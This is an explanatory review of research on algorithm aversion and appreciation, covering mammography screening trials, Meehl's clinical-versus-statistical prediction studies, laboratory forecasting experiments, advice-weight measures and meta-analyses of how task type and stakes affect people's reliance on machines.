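# Algorithm aversion: why domain experts discount machine judgements that outperform them, and whether being able to check the machine changes this

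## What algorithm aversion is and how it is measured

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or underweight a machine's forecast or classification when relying on it would give better results. "Machine" here means any formula, statistical model or machine-learning system that turns data into a forecast, classification or recommendation, including a points table that a clerk adds up by hand. Aversion matters most among domain experts, who have professional training and experience in the task and usually the authority to overrule the machine.

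Breast-cancer screening offers a clear example. In Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and a cancer-detection program read each mammogram, and radiologists then discussed the flagged images and decided which women to call back for more tests. The program flagged a 55-year-old woman, but the two radiologists did not recall her. Doctors later found a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

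Any reader misses some tumours, so the totals for the trial's 54,991 women are stronger evidence than this single case. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the program had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled after the program's flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's.

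That comparison probably makes the program look better than it is. The radiologists followed up the few program flags that looked most suspicious to them, and the 1,800 they dismissed may not have included cancers at the same rate. Dividing cancers by all flags is fairer. The program's 1,886 flags led to 19 cancers, and the radiologists' 1,858 flags led to 9. The program still found about twice as many cancers per flag, although radiologists followed up only a third as many of its flags as of their own. The trial's researchers add that the program may have picked up subtler signs, in which case distrust explains only part of the gap in follow-up.

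Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested a different software product on 15,356 German women in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Of the 115 cancers found, the software caught 102, the average radiologist 88, and two radiologists together 105. Four of the 13 cancers the software missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Software of this kind therefore finds more cancers than one radiologist and about as many as two, but a radiologist who overrules it is sometimes right.

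### Experts against formulas

The finding that a simple machine can match or beat a trained professional is about a century old. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people released on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each person, such as age, type of offence and number of previous offences, and counted how many favoured success. Prison psychiatrists also judged the parolees' prospects. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest such comparison they know of. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail. When two of them predicted failure, they were right about 30% and 51% of the time, compared with about 69% for Burgess's count. The psychiatrists could also leave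 doubtful cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' forecasts of students' grades with those of an equation that used two inputs, a student's school record and an aptitude score. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The two methods did equally well for women, but for men the equation's forecasts correlated 0.45 with later grades and the counsellors' 0.35, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

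Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the studies of this kind in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In "clinical" prediction an expert combined the facts in his head, and in "statistical" prediction a formula did. Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies, depending on the selection criteria, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's reservations that nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and that often nobody knew how skilled the clinicians were.

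Later research mostly removed those doubts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found machines about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl reported from the same analysis that the machine was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. A clear difference meant a gap about as large as 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula. More experience made little or no difference to how well they did, and the eight studies that favoured the expert had no field or profession in common. A smaller pooled analysis from 2006 had similar results, with 52% of its 48 comparisons favouring the formula and 10% the expert.

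However, half of those 136 studies ended in a near tie, and an expert who ignores an equally accurate machine loses no accuracy. To say that someone's aversion makes their judgements less accurate, we need evidence that the machine is better at that particular task.

Formulas do so well partly because experts are better at noticing things than at combining them. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study in which pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and then rated overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings was modestly related to survival.

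*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) starts from how these studies score predictions. Each prediction *p* receives a score *S*(*p*, *y*) once the outcome *y* is known, and the forecaster's result is the average score over all *N* cases.

average score = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*(*p*, *y*)

Suppose 100 parolees have identical recorded facts, and 70 of them will succeed. A rule that predicts success for all of them gets 70 right. An expert who knows the 70% rate might instead try to pick out the 30 failures by intuition. If that intuition is unrelated to who fails, the expert gets on average 49 of the successes and 9 of the failures right, or 58 in all. When forecasters have the same data and are scored on their average performance, none can do better than one who applies past rates consistently, provided the future resembles the past.

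An expert can improve on a statistical prediction by knowing something that the data leave out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. Meehl granted this, but replied that one can still count how often an expert's exceptions turn out to be right. Recht stresses that the result depends heavily on having a short list of possible outcomes, data that a machine can read, and success judged only on average. Deciding whether an X-ray of a weld shows a crack meets these conditions, but designing a bridge from scratch does not.

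Experts show algorithm aversion only when they see the machine's output and set it aside. A few early studies tested whether they do. In 1968 Lewis Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis on a personality test, and their diagnoses were less accurate than the rule alone. A 1986 experiment gave people a rule that picked the winner of a baseball award 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues, who report both studies, warn that researchers had tested this in only a few settings.

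### Three comparisons

The term came later, from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reported experiments on what people do after they see a machine err. Some authors still use the term only for that situation, while others use it for any reluctance to rely on machines. Studies also differ in what they compare reliance on the machine with, which is a larger source of confusion.

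One way to measure algorithm aversion is to have people choose between a machine's judgement and their own. In most of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Participants who chose their own may distrust machines, or they may trust themselves and would have been just as unwilling to use a human adviser's forecasts.

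Comparing the machine with another person removes that ambiguity. In one experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Other researchers give two groups the same advice but tell one that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from a person, so any difference in reliance is due to the label. When people rely more on the advice labelled as the algorithm's, researchers call it algorithm appreciation.

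Neither comparison shows whether people rely on the machine as much as they should. That requires a third comparison, between how much they rely on it and how much its accuracy warrants. This is the comparison that matters for safety, and it is the hardest to make because someone has to work out how much reliance was warranted.

### Advice weight

For numerical estimates, the standard measure is advice weight. A person makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate:

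advice weight = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose an engineer estimates that a steel bridge has 10 years of life left, sees a machine's estimate of 20, and settles on 13. The weight on the machine's advice is (13 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the engineer ignored the advice, and 1 means that the engineer adopted it. A negative weight means that the engineer moved away from the advice, though some researchers take absolute values and so lose the direction of the move. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. An average weight also doesn't show how individuals responded, since a mean of 0.3 could come from ten engineers who each moved 30% of the way, or from three who adopted the advice and seven who ignored it.

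People give most advice a low weight, whoever it comes from. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller) reports that the usual weight in experiments is 30 to 35%, whereas averaging one's own estimate with the adviser's would give the advice a weight of 50%. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's.

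The same engineer can therefore be averse on one measure and not on another. Suppose a colleague had suggested the same 20 years and the engineer had moved only to 12. The engineer would then be giving the colleague's advice a weight of 0.2 and the machine's 0.3, which is algorithm appreciation. But if the machine's accuracy warrants a weight of 0.7, the engineer is still relying on it far too little. The engineer might well also keep the first estimate of 10 if forced to choose between it and the machine's figure.

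The two standards also give different results in real data. Leffrang and colleagues asked 87 people to forecast a river's water level over ten rounds and stack sandbags to match, with a penalty for every centimetre of error. Everyone saw the same advice, which was badly wrong in the first round and good afterwards. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.40 when it was labelled "algorithm" and 0.31 when it was labelled "expert". This counts as algorithm appreciation when the two labels are compared, but 0.40 is still below the 0.50 that plain averaging would give. The groups were small, and the "expert" group was about seven years older on average, so the size of the gap between the labels is uncertain.

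Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found a similar pattern in a larger set of experiments where people estimated the number of people in a photograph. In one experiment, 514 participants each saw some advice labelled as an algorithm's and some labelled as the average guess of 5,000 people, and they gave the algorithm's about 0.07 more weight. All of the advice was the true count, so the best response under either label was to follow it completely, a weight of 1. The participants couldn't have known that, and formal models are needed to work out how much weight a careful person should give the advice with the information they had.

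### Under-reliance and over-reliance

Many machines give a verdict instead of a number: crack or no crack, recall or no recall. An expert then either follows the verdict or overrides it, and there are four possible results.

| | Machine is right | Machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert follows it** | Correct reliance | Over-reliance |
| **Expert overrides it** | Under-reliance | Correct override |

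The Stockholm woman's case was an example of under-reliance. Radiologists in the trial also made the opposite error. Of the 86 women they recalled on the program's flag alone, 67 turned out not to have cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the trial's first results had already raised the worry that radiologists agreed too readily with the program's false alarms and too seldom with its correct flags. A needless recall, which means extra tests and some anxiety, is much less serious than a missed tumour, which may be fatal.

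Experts can rely on a machine too little or too much, so greater use of it is not an improvement in itself. An inspector who accepts every verdict avoids under-reliance but misses all the machine's mistakes. It helps experts to tell the machine's good outputs from its bad ones, which requires some way of checking them.

### Three kinds of check

A record check compares the machine's past outputs with what turned out to be true. An engineer might compare a program's old forecasts of crack growth in bridge girders with the lengths that inspectors later measured. Research in Meehl's tradition settles disputes this way. The check shows how accurate the machine is on average, but not whether today's girder is a broken-leg case, an exception the program doesn't account for. A good record also doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. In the sandbag experiment, participants saw the adviser's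 average past error on screen beside every forecast, and they still gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.40.

In a reason check, the expert examines an explanation of how the machine reached its output. For example, software that reads X-rays of welds might highlight the part of the image that led it to report a crack, and the inspector might see that this part is a scratch on the film. Such a check is better at exposing a bad reason than at confirming a good one, because a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

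An answer check tests one output before anyone acts on it. If a program proposes a lighter bracket for an aircraft seat, an engineer can build one and load it until it breaks, without trusting the program or understanding how it works. In breast screening, the answer check is to recall the woman for further imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy. The Stockholm radiologists had to decide from the mammogram whether a flag justified a recall. Some outputs can't be tested in time. If the machine predicts that the bridge will last another 20 years, an engineer can measure the cracks and recalculate the loads, but can't test the forecast itself until the years have passed.

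## Laboratory experiments on what people do after a machine errs

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which a statistical model made better forecasts than the participants. Participants who first saw how the model's earlier forecasts had turned out were less willing to bet on it than those who had not seen it forecast, even though checking the record should have helped them pick the better forecaster.

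### How the 2015 studies worked

The 361 participants in Study 1, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, played the part of an admissions officer. They read eight facts about a real former MBA student, including test scores, interview quality and work experience, and estimated the student's percentile among classmates. The percentile reflected grades, the respect of other students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years later. The researchers had built a model from the same kinds of facts about past students. They told participants that "thoughtful analysts" had built it using hundreds of cases.

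Everyone would forecast ten students for money, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. The researchers varied what people saw before making that choice, splitting them at random into four groups of about 90:

- The control group saw no forecasts.
- The human group forecast 15 students and learned the true result after each one.
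- The model group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, each followed by the true result.
- The model-and-human group forecast 15 students and saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true result together.

The other four studies changed parts of this design.

| Study | Participants | Task | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361, laboratory | MBA students | Model or oneself, for ten forecasts |
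| 2 | 206, laboratory | MBA students | Model or oneself, for ten forecasts |
| 3a | 410, online | Air passengers | Model or oneself, for one forecast |
| 3b | 1,036, online | Air passengers | Model or oneself, for one forecast |
| 4 | 354, laboratory | MBA students | Model or a stranger, for ten forecasts |

In the airline task, participants estimated a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing air passengers, using facts such as its population rank and number of major airports. A perfect forecast earned $1, and each rank of error reduced the payment by 15 cents. Everyone in Study 2 saw both the model's record and their own, so that the researchers could test different ways of paying participants. In Study 4, each person saw what one participant in Study 1 had seen, and then bet on either the model or that participant.

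The model did better than people in every study. Its forecasts of MBA students' success had a correlation of 0.53 with the real results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. In the airline task, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.69. But the MBA model still missed by about 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for participants in Study 1. It came within 5 percentiles less than one time in five, and anyone who watched it for 15 rounds saw many large misses.

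### What people did after seeing the model's record

In all four studies that compared the groups, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model than people who had not. Seeing human forecasts, which contained larger errors, did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human. People who had seen both the model's and the human's forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of the 741 people in this group across the five studies had seen the model outperform the human.

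The size of the drop varied. The published test statistics imply that seeing both records cut the share of people choosing the model by roughly 40 percentage points in Study 1, 25 in Study 4 and 15 in the two airline studies. The model's lead was also much easier to see in the airline studies, where 324 of the 356 people who saw both records saw the model win, compared with 61 of 90 in Study 1. When the researchers left out people who had not seen the model win, the drop remained statistically significant in three of the studies but not in Study 3a, where they left out seven people. A large and visible lead may therefore make the drop smaller. This comparison is loose because the airline studies also used different participants and asked them to bet on only one forecast.

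Checking the record in the practice rounds led people to use the model less, even though it was the better forecaster. Participants in every group would have earned more on average by choosing it.

Choosing their own forecasts over the model's cost participants in Study 1 only about 40 cents on average, out of a possible $10. Of the 90 participants who saw both their own results and the model's, 29 had not seen the model do better. It was understandable for them to prefer their own forecasts, although they had seen only 15 cases and the model was based on hundreds. The other 61 had seen the model outperform them, so they did not have this reason.

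Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.63 among people who had seen both records. Average confidence in their own forecasts was similar in the two groups, at 2.70 and 2.66. People who had seen both records therefore trusted themselves and the model about equally, but most still chose their own forecasts. Across the five studies, most people chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human.

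Some of this loss of confidence in the model was justified. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. People who had seen both the model's record and their own expected about 16. They expected to get 9 right themselves, compared with 17 in the control group, when the true figure was about 2. They therefore still expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would.

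These answers are evidence against some researchers' suggestion that people prefer human judgement because they want a perfect forecast and think only a human could produce one. Even among participants in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 55% of those who had seen it forecast chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

People's confidence in their own forecasts also mattered. In Study 2, some participants earned $1 for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than 5 percentiles. They were about as confident in the model as the others, but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67), and fewer of them chose the model. People were also more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts in Study 4 than over their own in Study 1. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among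 people whose forecasts the machine would replace. If so, these studies could understate aversion among domain experts, because the participants were students and online workers with no career in admissions or air travel at stake.

### Appreciation before any errors

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency among lay people who had seen no record of the algorithm's performance. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below the person's actual weight. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people.

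The researchers expected taste and emotion to make a difference, so they repeated the experiment with less factual subjects. When 215 people forecast where songs would place on the Billboard chart, they gave the "algorithm" a weight of 0.37 and the "people" 0.21. When 286 people predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26.

The results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues showed the dating experiment to 119 academic researchers and offered them a chance to win $100 for accurately predicting the outcome. They reached most of the researchers through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision making. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's advice, but people had given human advice about 0.12 less.

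As in the sandbag experiment, people who favoured the algorithm still gave its advice too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice was one randomly chosen person's guess, while the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The best weight is about 0.5 for one equally skilled person's guess and close to 1 for the combined guess of 314 people, so participants underweighted the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

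### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways, including whether people could combine the advice with their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly asked people to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, while Logg and colleagues mostly let people adjust an estimate after receiving advice. This difference can matter, since Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

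However, having to choose between an algorithm and a person does not by itself produce aversion. In a new photograph experiment, Logg and colleagues let 52 people choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 chose the algorithm. They also reran the airline task from Study 3a with 403 people and no practice rounds. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when it was their own. People's preference for their own forecasts therefore explains part of the disagreement, but most still chose the model over themselves when they had not seen it make mistakes.

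The other important difference is whether participants saw the model make errors. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model's record either preferred the model or were about evenly split, which fits Logg and colleagues' own results. The two papers disagree much less than their titles suggest, because Logg and colleagues studied first impressions and the 2015 paper studied how those impressions change with experience.

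Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, had already found this pattern in a single forecasting experiment. Participants did not use human advice more than automated advice in general. After receiving bad advice, though, those with an automated adviser reduced their use of it significantly more than those with a human adviser did. Participants also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, even though they had no relationship with either.

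Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Aversion and Demonstrating the Ability to Learn*, more directly tested the effect of seeing an adviser's errors. They asked 452 online workers to imagine running a call centre and to estimate how many calls it would receive in a day, from facts such as the date, recent sales and whether a promotion was running. Everyone did eight practice rounds and then a ninth for money, in which they could revise their estimate after receiving advice. The adviser was described as either an "industry expert" or "prediction software", but gave the same advice under either name. Some people first saw the adviser's estimates in the ninth round, while others had also seen them in all eight practice rounds, along with how far off each one was.

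The adviser's practice errors also followed one of two patterns. A "steady" adviser was off by about 5 or 6% throughout. An "improving" adviser began with an error of 12% and got better until the eighth round, when both advisers were off by 4.5%. The table gives the average advice weight in the ninth round.

| What people had seen | Industry expert | Prediction software |
|---|---|---|
| No practice with the adviser | 0.58 | 0.75 |
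| Steady errors | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Shrinking errors | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The top row leans towards algorithm appreciation, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in groups of 68 and 83. Seeing steady errors clearly reduced the weight people gave the software's advice, from 0.75 to 0.40, but caused no similar drop for the expert's advice. The difference between the expert and the software after steady errors was only marginally significant, so the drop in weight given to the software's advice is the firmer result.

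The people who cut back may not have been making a mistake. In a trial run with other participants, Berger and colleagues found that people's own estimates were off by 5.5% on average, exactly as much as the steady adviser's, so the right weight for its advice was about 0.5. By that standard, people who had never seen the software work gave its advice too much weight, and people who had seen its steady errors gave it slightly too little. The record check brought them closer to the right weight. In the 2015 studies, however, the model was clearly better than the participants, so losing faith in it cost them money.

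### Machines that improve

Participants in the 2015 studies rated the model better than humans at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who thinks this way could see a person's error as a step towards doing better and a machine's error as a permanent fault. The belief was of little use in the experiment, because nobody received feedback during the paid forecasts and so had nothing to learn from.

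The bottom row of the call-centre table supports this explanation. People gave the improving software a weight of 0.64, significantly more than the 0.40 they gave the steady software, even though the improving software had the worse overall record (an average error of 6.3% against 5.5%). They gave the improving software and the improving expert similar weights. Both kinds of software were equally accurate by the last practice round, so people were responding to the trend in the errors. Expecting a falling error to keep falling is reasonable, but learning curves this smooth are rare in practice. A real machine-learning system can get worse after an update or when conditions change, and Berger and colleagues did not test how people react to that.

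People may use an algorithm more if they are told it learns, even if they don't see it improve. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) describes five studies with 1,167 participants, who could use algorithms or their advice in financial and healthcare tasks and earned money for doing well. They used algorithms labelled as "learning" more than the same kind of algorithm without the label. Use of the labelled algorithms also rose more steeply once the advice became accurate enough. A supplier could easily add the label to a system that wasn't improving, so a measured fall in errors is much better evidence for deciding how far to rely on a machine.

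### Does more feedback help?

Ten or 15 rounds may be too few for people to learn which forecaster is better. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, gave 143 German students 40 rounds. In each round, a student either predicted whether a share price would rise or fall or delegated the prediction to an algorithm, and earned 50 cents if the prediction was right.

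The researchers designed the task so that they knew the best strategy. The price followed a formula:

price = 32*A* + *B* − 18*C* + 44*D* + random shock

Students knew the formula and saw the four values *A* to *D* before each round. The algorithm calculated the price with the shock set to zero and predicted a rise if the result was above the previous price. The shock reversed the direction 30% of the time, so the algorithm was right 70% of the time, and nobody could do better from the information available. Guessing from the look of the price chart would be right about half the time. Students knew the 70% figure, and the researchers checked that they understood it. Students could do the algorithm's calculation themselves with a pocket calculator, but only five consistently did, and this had no advantage over delegating to the algorithm.

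Even so, only 28% of students used the algorithm in the first round. Use rose from an average of 25% over the first five rounds to 42% over the next five and 46% over the five after that. It then levelled off, averaging 51% over the last 20. The feedback seems to have helped, but after 40 rounds students still chose not to use the algorithm about half the time, even though no one could beat it.

Feedback raised use of the algorithm here but lowered it in the 2015 studies. One likely reason is that the students knew the error rate from the start, so the algorithm's misses should not have surprised them. After every round, they also saw how much they had earned and how much they would have earned by always delegating, so they could see what overruling the algorithm had cost them. Because they chose afresh each round, they could also try the algorithm without committing to it. The experiment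 can't separate these explanations. It also had no group that played 40 rounds without feedback, so it can't rule out that some students delegated more because they got tired of guessing.

In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) ran a three-week artificial stock market in which participants sometimes traded for themselves and sometimes had an algorithm trade for them. Whether participants adopted the algorithm depended mainly on how its earlier results compared with their own.

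A single bad error may also put people off an algorithm less than a run of ordinary ones. In the sandbag experiment by Leffrang and colleagues, following the bad first forecast cost people 30% of their starting money. The researchers expected people to turn against the algorithm straight afterwards, more than against the human expert, but found no sign of this. Over the nine good rounds that followed, use of the algorithm's advice rose more than use of the expert's. The two groups had only 42 and 45 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop after the first round. Still, the result suggests that people can treat an early failure as a one-off if good performance follows.

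### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have continued to find little general dislike of machines. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people online to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Some participants learned that human economists had written the answers, and others that AI chatbots had. One preregistered hypothesis was that people would favour the human answers, but Antoniou found no evidence that they did. Participants did not see either source make repeated errors, so the experiment measures first impressions and does not test the 2015 finding.

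In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tried the 2015 betting task on eight language models from 2024. They gave each model ten past predictions by a "human expert" and ten by an "algorithm", with one source right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models bet on the algorithm too often, even when it was the less accurate source, but gave human experts higher ratings when asked directly about trust. These results make language models poor substitutes for human participants in experiments on aversion.

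Feedback can also fail to correct the opposite mistake, relying too much on an algorithm. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) showed people a year of prices for an unnamed American share and asked them to forecast its price 30 days later. Depending on their group, participants could then bid for advice from a machine-learning algorithm, professional analysts or students before forecasting again. They bid most for the algorithm's forecasts and relied on them as heavily as on the analysts', although the algorithm's were the least accurate of the three.

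People in that experiment had received little feedback, so Hanaki and colleagues ran a second one with frequent, detailed reports on how good the advice had been and how much participants had gained or lost by buying it. People still paid more than the advice was worth, especially when it came from the algorithm. They changed their bids mainly when the advice had made their forecasts more accurate, and gave much less weight to whether the improvement had covered the price.

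## How the kind of task changes reliance on machines

Participants in these experiments guessed weights from photographs, forecast share prices and ranked states by air traffic. A single experiment rarely shows how much its result depended on the task, so researchers combine many experiments in a meta-analysis. They average a number from each comparison, called an effect size, and give more weight to the more precise effect sizes.

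Studies use different scales, so researchers first convert the results to a common unit. The usual one is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average response to the machine − average response to the human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individual responses vary. Suppose people rate their trust in a machine at 4.4 out of 7 on average and their trust in a human at 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Then *d* is −0.6 / 1.2 = −0.5. Negative values mean aversion and positive values mean appreciation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.5 means one person's rating of the machine would be higher than another person's rating of the human about 36% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

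### What the pooled studies found

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. As they expected, people favoured a machine when it seemed more capable than a human and the task did not seem to need personal treatment (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise, people favoured the human (*d* = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives forecasting a product's sales as an example of a task where people favour the machine. For diagnosing skin cancer, people favour a doctor even if the machine is as good, because they want the diagnosis to take account of them as individuals.

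A supplement by Qin and colleagues gives the average *d* for each combination, after removing eight outliers:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine seems more capable** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **Machine seems less capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People predictably prefer a machine that seems more capable. The top right cell is more informative because it suggests that people can still be averse to a capable machine, but it rests on only 27 effect sizes. Results also vary a lot between studies. Even for the most favourable combination, Qin and colleagues would expect the effects in 80% of new studies to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find aversion. Coders rated capability and personal treatment by reading about the tasks, and participants may have seen those tasks differently.

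In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found mild aversion on average (*d* = −0.21). Aversion was weaker in recent studies, especially when people rated a machine's competence. Since 2020, people have on average rated machines about as competent as humans (*d* = 0.02), but their behavioural responses have remained somewhat negative (*d* = −0.19). People may accept that a machine is competent and still be reluctant to use it.

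Zehnle and colleagues also report weaker aversion in more realistic studies, but the evidence is weak when each realistic feature is considered separately. The average *d* was −0.16 in studies where participants had money at stake and −0.22 in the others. It was −0.14 where researchers measured actual behaviour and −0.23 where they did not. Field studies found slightly more aversion than other studies. All these differences could easily be due to chance.

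Whether the human alternative was an expert made a clearer difference. People were averse to the machine when the alternative was an expert (−0.27) but had no preference when it was a non-expert (0.01). This may partly explain why Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation, since their participants usually compared an algorithm with other ordinary people.

These averages are a poor guide to what domain experts do at work. About 85% of the effect sizes in the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues were not based on actual behaviour, and the studies were about consumers. The papers that Qin and colleagues pooled include studies of restaurant guests, job applicants and news readers, although a few concern professionals, such as teachers taking advice from a computer model. Someone who uses a machine, such as an engineer with a new inspection program, may also see it differently from someone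 affected by its judgements. According to MIT Sloan's article, a recruiter may regard sorting CVs as impersonal work that suits a machine, while the applicants regard it as very personal.

### Objective and subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 people and two online field studies with over 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide*, a short account from the same year, they explain that consumers often expect algorithms to do badly at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion.

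Describing a task differently can change how objective it seems. According to Boston University's summary of the research, people were more likely to click on an advertisement for dating advice from an algorithm when the text presented quantifiable data as the best way to choose whom to date.

The pooled studies give this idea less support. Zehnle and colleagues found an average *d* of −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate 93 decisions for how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involved, and neither rating helped predict when people would favour the machine. Logg and colleagues also found algorithm appreciation for predictions of how much a stranger would like a date, a highly subjective task.

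These findings can be reconciled if reliance depends on how the user sees the task. Castelo and colleagues changed people's perceptions of a task, whereas the pooled studies compared different tasks that people other than the users had classified. An engineer who has had to decide which loads to assume and which old drawings to believe may see estimating a bridge's remaining life as a matter of judgement, and so may trust a program less, even though an outsider might consider the task pure calculation.

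### Grave and trivial consequences

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, found that people chose the more accurate algorithm less often when more was at stake. They had predicted the opposite, expecting people to choose more carefully when the stakes were higher. They asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that could deliver a service through either an algorithm or human experts. The algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the experts 60%. A student earned €4 for a success, so choosing the experts cost 40 cents on average.

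Each student saw one of six services. Three could do serious harm if they went wrong: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. Of the students who saw a serious service, 49% chose the experts, compared with 29% of those who saw a more trivial one.

These services differ in more than their consequences. For example, computer weather forecasts are more familiar than self-driving cars. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 150 students the same business decision and changed only how much it mattered to the company. When the company's survival was at risk, 31% chose a management consultant over a more successful computer program, compared with 17% when little was at stake. A difference this large would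 arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. The effect was larger among the business students, but they were only part of an already small sample.

Other research is mixed. Filiz, Judek and colleagues cite an experiment by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which the seriousness of an algorithm's error did not affect how people reacted. In the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, aversion was somewhat stronger for high-stakes tasks (−0.28 against −0.17), but this difference could also be due to chance.

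Choosing the less successful source was a mistake in these experiments, because students' pay depended only on the success rate. Outside the laboratory, some failures are worse than others, and a success rate doesn't measure this. An inspector could reasonably prefer a colleague who misses more small cracks than a program does but never misses a large one. To justify that preference, the inspector would need to check both records, counting large and small cracks separately.

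### Predictable and uncertain outcomes

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 people. It found that people are less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome is more uncertain.

They attribute this to people's diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12. People who feel this way will take a risk on a forecaster with a better chance of being almost exactly right, even if that forecaster's errors are larger on average.

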